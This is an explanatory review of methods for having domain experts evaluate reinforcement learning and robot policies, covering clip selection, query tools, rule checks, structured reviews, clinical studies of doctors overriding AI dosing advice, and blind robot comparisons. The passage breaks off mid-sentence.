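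In a study of 192 Prolific participants, 75.5% considered a text summary written by a language model better than a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video for understanding a policy that unlocks doors on a small grid. But the text gave no significant advantage when participants matched a summary to one of three short videos of different policies. Some participants liked that the text explained why the policy acted as it did. These explanations were guesses, because the language model had seen only the policy's observations, actions and rewards.

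Admoni and colleagues also asked six graduate students who research reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of each policy and write their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the system's text covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of its points. Some of the points they rejected may have been true of episodes they didn't see.

The example summary they published contains clear errors. It refers to 70 episodes when the model had received 50, apparently because the model confused the number with the 70-step limit. It also suggests that the policy could see only nearby objects, although the researchers had let it see everything in front of it. More seriously, it mentions no failed episodes, although the researchers had asked for success rates. The policy failed 7% of the time, which would be three or four episodes out of 50. Newer models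 would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but any summary of general patterns can leave out rare events, which are often what a safety evaluator is looking for.

Building the summary directly from the logs avoids invented claims. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, draw a diagram of which robots in a team did which tasks and in what order, and prove that it agrees with every robot's log. Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these diagrams, against 3.1 with an adapted older method. But each diagram covers only one episode. With nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so someone still has to choose which to show.

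### A selection rule for an hour of an expert's time

These studies used games and small grids, and their participants were mostly crowd workers and students. None of the participants was a clinician or professional driver judging a policy in their own field. In most of the tasks, they compared policies or told them apart. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) set a harder test, asking people to predict a policy's actions in states that the summary had not shown, including in a simulator of HIV treatment. The closest example to real expert review is probably the check of six influential transitions by one intensive-care specialist, but those transitions came from records of doctors' decisions.

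The evidence doesn't settle which mix of clips is best, but each way of choosing them misses something that another can show. For an expert with an hour, 40 clips of 90 seconds is a reasonable starting point.

| Clips | How to choose them | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random | Draw episodes at the frequencies expected in use, and take a random stretch of each | Makes the policy look dependable, because rare situations are usually absent |
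| 10 important | Take five from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and five disagreements with a reference policy | Overstates how eventful ordinary use is, and misses dangers that neither policy has learned about |
| 10 failing | Take one from each cluster of failures, including some that the reference policy also failed | Makes the policy look worse than it is, and covers only failures that the search could find |

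The evaluator should shuffle the clips without telling the expert which group each came from, but count the verdicts for each group separately. Suppose the expert objects to 1 random clip, 3 important ones and 9 failing ones. The total, 13 out of 40, mostly reflects how the evaluator chose the clips. Only the random group can be used to estimate how often the expert would object to the policy's behaviour in ordinary use. One objection in 20 random clips gives an estimate of 5%, with an upper bound of about 22%.

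Situations the expert listed as critical should take priority over the least important clips. For example, if the expert listed a construction closure and none of the clips include one, the evaluator should set one up and show it. For a repaired policy, about half of the failing clips should come from configurations that the old version passed and the new one fails.

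## Letting an expert question the policy

After watching a fixed selection of clips, an expert will often want to see something the clips don't show. A driving instructor who notices the car braking late behind a lorry can't tell from one clip whether the car always does this. They need more clips of the car behind lorries, and some behind other vehicles for comparison.

### Searching recordings by description

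Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024) built ASQ-IT, a tool that finds clips of a policy matching a user's description. It searches recordings of the policy, so it requires only black-box access.

Before the session, someone who knows the task lists features that are either true or false at any moment, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A program labels every frame of the recordings with these features. The user then picks from drop-down menus how the clip should start and end and, optionally, a condition on what happens in between. For example, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and has the "behind another car" feature change along the way.

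The tool translates this request into temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ FG lane 4

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The last part therefore requires the car to reach lane 4 and still be there when the clip ends. If the user wants the car to stay behind another vehicle until it reaches lane 4, the formula becomes

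(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4),

where X means "from the next frame" and U means "until".

A program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labelled frames in order and stops when it finds a complete match. The tool then reads backwards from that point to find where the match began. Because it reads each recording at most twice, the search time grows in proportion to the length of the recordings. In ten trial queries, translating the request, searching and making the video took about 1.7 seconds in total.

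Amitai and colleagues chose menus because requests that people typed freely were often too vague, such as "The Frog can jump longer" for the video game Frogger. The menus for their highway simulator allow 30,000 different queries, but users also asked for options the menus lacked, such as setting the car's speed and its distance from other cars, and seeing how it dealt with obstacles and emergency vehicles. A domain expert should therefore help choose the features before anyone labels the recordings.

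ASQ-IT can only find situations that occurred in the recordings. If a search for the car overtaking an ambulance returns nothing, the policy may avoid overtaking ambulances, or the recordings may not include any ambulances. The evaluator can tell which by searching for ambulances alone.

### Two studies of ASQ-IT

The first study tested whether people without training in logic could use the tool. After about ten minutes of instruction, 38 participants recruited through Prolific matched queries to videos and written descriptions in six questions with four options each. The researchers excluded two others who finished unusually fast. About 90% of participants answered correctly on four of the questions, and the group did significantly better than guessing on all six. About 90% of the wrong answers came from misunderstanding the conditions or confusing "behind" with "in front of". An evaluator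 can catch such errors by having the expert watch one result and confirm that it shows what they meant.

The second study tested whether queries help people find a fault. The researchers combined a highway policy that drove normally with one that tried to hit other cars. The second policy took over when the car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two videos of the fault, suggested what triggered it, and then used a tool to check their ideas. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used a fixed set of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Naming the exact trigger earned 3 points, including it among several suggestions earned 2, and a partly correct answer earned 1.

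| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the tool to check | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who ended with the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their first suggestions, but three of those four abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They could not request the clips that would have confirmed it or ruled out the alternatives. One, who watched 108 videos, said seeing more of the same "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first suggestions, and four of those six improved their scores.

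These numbers are too small to show that ASQ-IT is better. If the two tools were equally good, a difference at least this large in the number of people who found the exact trigger would occur about 32% of the time. The task also suited ASQ-IT, because users could select both parts of the trigger from its menus. If the fault had depended on the car's speed, they could not have searched for it. The results fit Amitai and colleagues' suggestion to start with a fixed summary to get ideas and then use queries to test them.

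### Checking a policy's predictions against rules

Some policies plan by predicting what would follow from each of several actions and choosing the action with the best predicted result. An expert can't read thousands of these predictions, but can often write a rule that identifies impossible ones.

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapts CheckList, a method for testing language software, into a tool for experts to question a policy. The paper tries the tool on a policy that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops. The troops march along two lanes, and a player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. At each decision, the policy predicts the state of the game up to two rounds ahead. The tool stores these predictions in a database, where the user can check them against three kinds of rule.

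| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Within one predicted state | A player with no building for a type of troop has no troops of that type |
| Between one state and the next | A base never gains health |
| Symmetry | Swapping the two lanes swaps the predictions |

To check the second rule for the enemy's top base, the user types a condition that describes a violation:

outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0

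The tool then highlights every prediction in which that base gains more than 5 points of health in a round, out of a maximum of 2,000.

The policy won 80% to 90% of its games against other learned policies. Its developers applied such rules to a game it had lost and found errors that a win rate would not have shown. Of the 103,520 state changes it predicted during the game, 26,540 (26%) broke the rule about the enemy's top base. It also predicted troops called immortals in 663 states where it had no building to produce them, and 611 of those states came at its last decision before losing. The developers suspected that it had too little experience with immortals, which it rarely bought.

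In a separate study, seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but did not know the game used the tool for two hours, including a half-hour tutorial. They wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game, so every violation was a real flaw in the policy's predictions. Another 12 described what usually happens, so a person would have to check each violation. The remaining 16 were wrong, and violations of them reflected only the student's misunderstanding of the game. About two thirds of the usable rules were original rather than based on examples the students had seen. One student wrote that a player whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in that lane, and found that the policy's predictions violated this rule.

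A wrong prediction affects play only if it changes the chosen action, and one underlying mistake can produce thousands of violations of a single rule, so the number of violations does not measure the harm they do. The evaluator should correct some of the predictions and check whether the policy then chooses a different action. The method also requires access to predictions that people can read, which rules out policies that plan with learned internal states, such as MuZero.

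### Reviewing decisions in a fixed order

An expert with good tools may still use them haphazardly. The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for judging policies.

1. A facilitator explains the task, how the session will work and what the policy is supposed to achieve.
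2. The expert says what should happen over the next few decisions.
3. The expert watches those decisions and describes what happened.
4. The expert suggests why it happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting. Only then does the facilitator show the policy's own explanation, such as its predictions for each option.
5. The expert says whether they would let the policy make these decisions for them, and what they would change.
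6. The expert repeats steps 2 to 5 for later decisions, then sums up what went well and what did not.

In two early studies without a comparison group, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then reported a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI. Everyone watched a Tug-of-War policy lose a game and examined its predictions at two decisions. These predictions contained ten errors that the researchers had found in the policy, some of them exaggerated to make them easier to notice. The 33 people in the review group also had to say why the policy acted as it did and what they would change, finish checking one option before starting another, and describe each problem in a set form, with a label if they wished.

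| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Errors found as a share of problems reported | 18% | 12% |

The review group did better on all ten errors, but it also spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain part of the difference. Both groups predicted the policy's next move before seeing it, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting helps. The prediction step is still worth keeping, because experts who have written down what they expect can't later persuade themselves that they expected whatever the policy did.

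Even with the procedure, the average person missed more than three quarters of the errors in a two-hour session. Using several experts would help. If each independently had a 23% chance of finding any given error, five would together find about 73% of the errors, although in practice they would probably miss many of the same ones. Most reports did not lead to a new known error, so the evaluator needs to check each report before counting it against the policy.

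### Explanations that raise confidence but not accuracy

Step 4 of the review includes the policy's explanation, and many researchers have built tools to generate explanations automatically. People may like an explanation without learning anything useful from it.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested explanations of how a policy could have avoided a failure. The method takes the last five actions before a crash on a simulated highway and uses a genetic algorithm to search for a similar sequence that avoids the crash. The search favours sequences that change few actions, change them late, and still work when the other cars behave differently. It found at least one sequence that avoided the crash for 89% of 247 crashes.

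The researchers then recruited 60 people through Prolific. Half saw ten crashes with full explanations, which gave the action to change and what to do instead. The others saw explanations that gave only the action to change. Both groups then judged nine new crashes with no explanations. Those who had seen full explanations identified the action to change in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for the others. They chose a correct alternative in 17.03% of cases, compared with 18.5%. Neither difference was significant. But the first group rated its explanations significantly more useful and reported significantly more confidence in its understanding of the policy.

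The study had no group without explanations, so both kinds may have helped equally or not at all. It tested what people could apply to new crashes, not whether an explanation helped them understand the crash it described. The study doesn't rule out a benefit for experts, whom the researchers hope to study next.

ACTER may be more useful for checking whether a crash was avoidable, since it also replays each alternative with different random events. On the highway, alternatives worked in an average of 85% of these replays. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found an alternative for every failure, but none worked in the replays, so they may have depended on the exact weather.

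Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. They suggest, for example, asking people to predict the policy's next action, identify its goal and say what would have to change for it to act differently. An evaluator can test prediction by pausing a clip and asking the expert what the car will do next. If explanations don't improve the expert's predictions, greater confidence in the policy is not evidence that the expert understands it better.

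### Scoring explanations by the bugs they help fix

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps someone repair a faulty policy. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for this, EvalXRL. The researchers would damage a policy's training or environment in a known way, then give the policy and one explanation method to a language model that can write code, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The model could use the method any number of times within a fixed budget before submitting a repair.

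If P stands for performance on the task, the repair score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a policy scores 100 when it works properly and 40 when broken. If the model raises it to 85 with an explanation method, the repair score is 0.75. If the model reaches 70 without one, the score is 0.5, and the benchmark credits the method with the difference of 0.25. In another comparison, the researchers would simply tell the model what is wrong, to show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault rather than fixing it.

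The planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes a policy short-sighted, and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. One policy for cooling a data centre would train only on summer weather and then have to work in winter, though its code would contain no errors.

Rachum and colleagues have published only the design so far, so they cannot yet rank explanation methods. They expect different methods to suit different faults, and at least one to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a symptom instead of the cause. They also cite an earlier study in which explanations helped non-experts find the flaw in a Space Invaders policy that could not see its own ship. After watching the policy play, 57% identified the flaw, and this rose to 90% after they saw altered game images that would have changed the policy's actions.

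A future ranking would apply most directly to developers, because the language model in EvalXRL can read the source code and retrain the policy, while a driving instructor judging someone else's policy can do neither. A method that presents its results as text may also suit a language model better than a person. The researchers plan to compare the model's verdicts with those of about 12 people who know software engineering, but this comparison would still leave out experts in the task itself.

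### A session with a driving policy

This invented session shows how an instructor and a tester could combine these methods. In one of the random clips, the car follows a lorry on a dual carriageway. The lorry moves over, revealing cones across the lane, and the car brakes hard and stops just short of them. The instructor suspects that the car follows lorries too closely to see what is ahead, and writes down a prediction that it will brake hard if a lorry hides the cones, but not if it is following a low car.

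The tester labels the recordings with three new features: "behind a lorry", "behind a low car" and "cones within 20 metres". The instructor first asks for clips that start behind a lorry and end near cones, with the condition that "behind a lorry" changes. The instructor then runs two more queries for comparison.

| What was ahead before the cones | Matching clips | Clips with hard braking |
|---|---|---|
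| A lorry that moved over | 12 | 3 |
| A low car that moved over | 15 | 0 |
| Clear road | 40 | 0 |

The results fit the prediction but don't prove it. If lorries and low cars had the same effect, all three cases of hard braking would still fall among the 12 lorry clips about 8% of the time. The recordings contain no more examples, and the car didn't hit the cones in any of them.

The tester therefore sets up a new configuration in the simulator. The car follows 12 metres behind a lorry, which moves aside two seconds before it would reach the cones. In 50 runs with different random events, the car hits the cones 17 times. The tester then replaces the lorry with a low car, keeps everything else the same, and gets no collisions in 50 runs. A reference policy, which drops back when it can't see past the lorry, passes all 50 runs with the lorry.

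The instructor's suspicion has led to an avoidable failure that the tester can reproduce. The tester adds the configuration to the test set, along with versions that vary the following distance and how late the lorry moves over, so that a repaired policy can't pass by learning one exact case. The 17 collisions don't count towards the estimated failure rate until someone finds out how often lorries hide lane closures on the roads where the car will drive.

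## How reliable experts' verdicts are

The tester could confirm the driving instructor's suspicion about lorries by running the same scene 50 times. Many expert verdicts can't be checked this way. If an intensive-care doctor calls a recommended dose dangerous, nobody can ethically give it to the patient to find out. The evaluator then has to know how often doctors reject bad recommendations (the detection rate) and how often they reject good ones (the false-alarm rate). Both rates are necessary because a doctor who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate.

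### A simulated ward round

The 2025 experiment in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* measured both rates. In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse.

1. The doctor examined the patient and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour.
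2. The doctor rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
3. A screen showed the doses recommended by an AI system, with four kinds of explanation.
4. The doctor could change the prescription, and answered the same questions again.
5. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

Of the 228 trials, 76 had unsafe advice and 152 had safe advice. The researchers had invented all the advice, but told the doctors that the system had done well on past records.

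Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% detection rate in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who let the advice through but asked for a senior opinion. That figure is generous, because doctors asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, a share that rose to 57% after unsafe advice. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the unsafe dose, but the experiment did not include one.

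Even 83% is probably higher than doctors would achieve in real use. The researchers acknowledge that they may have inflated the result by defining unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A third of the advice was unsafe, which may have kept the doctors alert, and they had no other patients waiting.

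The 29% is harder to interpret. The researchers had explained that a doctor might disagree with a dose without considering it dangerous enough to stop. But doctors given the same information about a patient prescribed widely different doses, so some may have stopped a safe dose because it was far from their own.

In one unsafe trial per doctor, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted unsafe advice they had initially stopped.

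*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, almost entirely because they looked more at the recommended doses. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times, up from 75, but this difference could be chance in such a small group. They did not go back to the chart or monitor more often. They seem to have noticed that a dose was wrong without using the explanations to work out why. They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations. ACTER's explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, which is another reason not to rely on such ratings.

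### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a policy makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 1 in 100 is unsafe, and doctors stop them at the rates in the experiment.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 83 | 2,871 | 2,954 |
| Accepted | 17 | 7,029 | 7,046 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 97% of the stopped recommendations are safe. If u is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of stopped recommendations that are unsafe is

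ud / (ud + (1 − u)f).

In the experiment, one third of the recommendations were unsafe, and 59% of the doctors' stops were justified. If only 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors were just as accurate, 3% of their stops would be justified. For half of the stops to be justified at that rate, doctors would have to stop fewer than 1% of safe recommendations.

As the last check before treatment, the doctor still protects patients by reducing the number of unsafe doses that reach them from 100 to 17. But the doctor also rejects about 35 good recommendations for each bad one stopped. If the doctor's own dose is just as good, this only takes extra time. If the policy's doses are usually better, patients do slightly worse each time a good one is rejected. In that case, the check is worth having only if an unsafe dose does more than 35 times as much harm, on average, as overriding a good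 one. That is plausible for a fatal overdose, but less so for a dose that slightly delays recovery.

The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can learn by counting objections. Doctors would object to 29% of a perfectly safe policy's recommendations, and to 29.5% if 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe. Telling these rates apart would take about 27,000 reviews. The evaluator therefore cannot treat the share of random clips an expert objects to as a failure rate, and has to investigate each objection.

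The figure of 17 missed doses also depends on doctors catching a real policy's mistakes as often as invented ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A faulty blood pressure reading, for example, could mislead both the policy and the doctor.

### Plausible errors

Experiments with medical image readers and family doctors suggest that less obvious errors are much harder to catch. None of them tested a reinforcement learning policy, but the experts' task was similar. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When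 the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers invented these suggestions too, but a wrong category on a rating scale is probably less obvious than a huge overdose.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used a model's real mistakes. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, and most of them also saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When GPT-4 was wrong, these radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis between 25% and 80% of the time, depending on the format of its answer. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses misled them most often. Step-by-step reasoning misled them about 30% of the time, and radiologists who saw it were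 12 percentage points more accurate than those who had no help. So explanations can help experts judge advice, even though the eye movements recorded in intensive care showed no clear sign of this.

An expert who gives the same wrong answer as the system may not have copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by hiding the system's suggestions in some consultations. Thirteen family doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the system in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestions, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. The difference could be due to chance. The doctors would probably have made many of the shared errors anyway, which is the overlap that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns about. One of the three researchers works for the company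 that makes the system.

### Preference and adoption in diabetes care

Many studies report how often experts prefer or accept a policy's decisions but do not measure how well the experts detect bad ones. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to set insulin doses for hospital patients with diabetes, partly by rewarding good blood sugar levels and partly by having it imitate doctors. Experts then judged the policy in several ways.

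| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Average difference from doses set by three senior specialists | Policy 1.18 units; junior doctors 1.46, intermediate 1.27, senior 0.95 |
| Blind choice between the policy's plan and the treating doctor's, 40 cases | Experts preferred the policy's plan 64.2% of the time |
| The same choice at least two weeks later | 65.8% |
| Bedside review of 40 plans, repeated after at least two weeks | Doctors adopted 77.5% on the second review, more than on the first |
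| Trial with 16 patients | Doctors adopted 90.2% of recommendations |

The first test scores a policy on how closely it matches the specialists, so a policy that chose better doses than they did would score worse than one that copied them. The blind choice is stronger evidence because the experts could not favour the policy or mark it down for being a machine.

The similar totals in the repeat review do not by themselves show that the experts were consistent. The two percentages correspond to 77 and 79 out of 120 verdicts, from three experts on 40 cases each. Even if the experts had no memory of a case and no stable opinion about it, about 54% of their verdicts would have matched by chance. An evaluator needs to count how many individual verdicts stayed the same.

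The rise in bedside adoption is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues attribute it to growing trust, which may mean the doctors had learned the advice was good, or only that they had got used to accepting it. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L with no severe episodes of low blood sugar, but the trial had no comparison group, and blood sugar might also have improved under the hospital's doctors alone.

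In a later trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 149 patients were randomly assigned to have their insulin doses set by senior doctors or by a system from the same hospital group. Patients' blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors, which met the trial's preset standard for the system being no worse. The trial based this comparison on patients' blood sugar, not on experts' opinions of the doses.

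Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Such a high rate could mean that almost all the advice was good, or that the doctors had stopped checking it closely. The trial contained no deliberately bad recommendations, so the adoption rate cannot show whether the doctors would have caught one.

### One physiotherapist and 72 cases

*Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that chooses arm-exercise video games for people recovering from a stroke. After each session, the policy can keep the same game, switch to a similar one, move to a harder type or move to an easier type. A physiotherapist reviewed 72 cases and chose one of these four actions for each before seeing the policy's choice. The policy's choice matched the physiotherapist's in 63 cases (87.5%).

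Some of this agreement would occur by chance. In the real sessions, the policy moved up about 15 times out of 36, moved down 10 times, kept the game 6 times and switched 5 times. A reviewer who picked actions at random with the same frequencies would agree with it about 30% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa), a standard correction for this, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

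If those frequencies hold for all 72 cases, κ is (0.875 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.82, which is high.

The choice of reviewer and cases makes the result less impressive. The same physiotherapist had helped set the policy's rewards, so the review partly tested whether the policy had learned that person's preferences. Half of the cases were generated by computer, and the others came from three healthy adults. The physiotherapist also saw the policy's choice before saying whether they agreed, so the 63 may include cases where seeing it changed their mind. Agreement with one version of the policy also may not apply to the next, since policies trained separately in the same way chose different actions in 18% of states.

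### Designing an expert review

These studies suggest several precautions. Experts should write down their own decision before they see the policy's, as the intensive-care doctors and the physiotherapist did. The evaluator can then measure how far the advice moved them:

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A doctor who first prescribes 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and settles on 0.15 has moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. Deciding before seeing the advice may make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but hardly helped when doctors saw them afterwards. A hospital might therefore show the recommendation first in everyday care, but an evaluator needs the expert's independent opinion.

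The expert should also not know which decisions came from the policy, a precaution that researchers also take in trials of robot policies. The evaluator therefore has to remove giveaways, such as doses with three decimal places. Mixing in decisions by respected doctors shows how often experts disagree with their colleagues. If experts reject 29% of the policy's doses and 27% of their colleagues' doses, most of the objections probably reflect differences in practice.

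Planted errors show whether experts can catch mistakes. Some should be subtle. Real failures of the policy or its earlier versions are better than invented ones because they are the kind of mistake the expert will face. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of an expert's detection rate. If an expert catches 18, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The evaluator should plant errors only in simulated or past cases, where they cannot affect a patient's care.

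Having experts judge some cases again a few weeks later, in a different order, shows how stable each expert's verdicts are. If each expert reverses 20% of their own verdicts, disagreement between two experts in 20% of cases may come entirely from this inconsistency rather than from different views.

Several experts should judge each case separately, and at least some of them should have had no part in designing the policy or its reward. The three judges in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues agreed closely (κ = 0.90) without knowing which diagnoses were made with AI help. They only had to decide whether a diagnosis matched a known answer, so experts who choose treatments will probably agree less. Doctors with similar training can also make the same mistake, so high agreement does not prove that their verdicts are accurate. As with failure definitions, the evaluator should keep every verdict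 and its reasons, not only the majority view.

### When the policy may be better than the expert

Suppose experts make the wrong decision 10% of the time. A perfect policy would agree with them at most 90% of the time, while a policy that copied all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time. A test that required 95% agreement would reject the perfect policy and approve the copy. But a policy that agreed 90% of the time could also be making dangerous mistakes in the other 10%, and the agreement rate alone would not distinguish it from the perfect policy.

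*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a policy may recommend unusual treatments that are better on average but sometimes worse, without giving the doctor enough context to tell which is which. Similarly, the Go program KataGo beats professionals, so their objections to its moves are usually weak evidence of a mistake, but even amateurs can recognise the circular attack that defeats it. In the radiology study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice, but overriding it was still right when its diagnosis was wrong.

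Even when experts find unusual advice reasonable, they may have good grounds for not following it. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026) asked 24 doctors about a neural network's recommendations that departed from diabetes guidelines. The doctors often considered the advice reasonable but did not routinely follow it. They worried about cost and side effects, preferred to reduce insulin gradually, and thought some patients' blood sugar was too high for them to stop insulin.

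In past records, 22 of 34 patients whose treatment matched the network's advice met their blood sugar and weight targets, compared with 20 of 37 whose treatment matched the guidelines. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Most of the researchers work for the company developing the network. The evidence is weak, so the doctors' caution was reasonable. A larger study of blood sugar and weight would still not address their concern about cost.

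When an expert objects to a policy's action, the evaluator can ask what they think will go wrong. "I wouldn't do that" is hard to test, but "her blood pressure will fall below 55 within the hour" can be compared with the records of similar patients who received that dose, if there are enough of them. For a driving policy, the evaluator can run the scene in a simulator. If the predicted harm occurs, the expert has found a failure, but if it repeatedly fails to occur, the expert may have learned something from the policy. The evaluator should list the remaining disagreements separately, without counting them as failures or dismissing them as prejudice.

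How to treat an unresolved disagreement depends on what happens if the expert is right. A hospital could reasonably accept slightly unusual insulin doses after a trial in which patients did as well as under senior doctors. It should be slower to accept a dose that an expert thinks could kill someone, because a trial of ordinary size can easily miss rare disasters. No patient in the trial by Ying and colleagues had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial covered 760 recommendations, so by the 3/n rule, which treats each as independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 episode per 250 recommendations.

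## Comparing robot policies in blind trials at many sites

Experts can often tell which of two attempts at the same task was better, even when they can't tell whether a single decision was right. Robotics researchers have built large tests around such comparisons. The tested policies control robot arms and humanoids based on camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the laptop".

Developers train most of these policies by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They start with a network already trained on images and text. People then steer robots through many tasks by remote control, and the network learns, without a reward, to predict their actions from the camera recordings. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. Testing it raises the same problems as testing a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

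### Slow trials and favourable set-ups

Physical tests take a lot of work. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of one policy with its rivals that took more than 2,500 runs and 100 hours of labour. Simulators are faster but can misjudge a policy. In a simulated copy of the *AutoEval* set-up, one policy performed very poorly at putting a plastic eggplant in a sink, although it usually succeeded with the real robot. Such errors affect some policies more than others, so they can change a ranking. NVIDIA reports that rankings from its RoboLab simulator correlate strongly with real-world results, but this kind of check can rest on little data. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), another simulated benchmark, compared simulated and real results for three policies on one task.

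Real-world results also depend on who sets up the test. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had three groups of testers run the same policies on two tasks. The policies' developers got better results than the other testers. The developers noticed where earlier runs had succeeded and put the objects in those "sweet spots", while appearing to place them at random. People who had only read the instructions got unstable results.

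One remedy is to standardise the test. Yakefu and colleagues overlay a reference photograph on the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. *RoboDojo* (2026) uses 18 fixed tasks and, for comparison, has expert human operators perform them with the same equipment. But a short list of fixed tasks covers few of the situations a general-purpose robot will meet, and developers can tune their policies to those tasks.

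### How RoboArena works

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and surroundings, though all used the same model of robot arm.

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without naming them.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The evaluator runs one policy, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs the other.
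4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one they prefer, and explains why.

As in clinical review, blinding stops evaluators from favouring a policy they know. They may still choose test conditions that particularly suit one policy, but only by chance.

Despite the blinding, a developer who also evaluates could in principle recognise their own policy, because developers host the policies they submit and evaluators receive the network addresses of the two policies they compare. Atreya and colleagues have not tested how well the system withstands dishonest evaluators. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left assigned comparisons unfinished. This would bias the ranking if they tended to drop the ones that were going badly for their own policy.

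### From pairs to a ranking

The standard way to turn paired results into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ, and the probability that policy A beats policy B is

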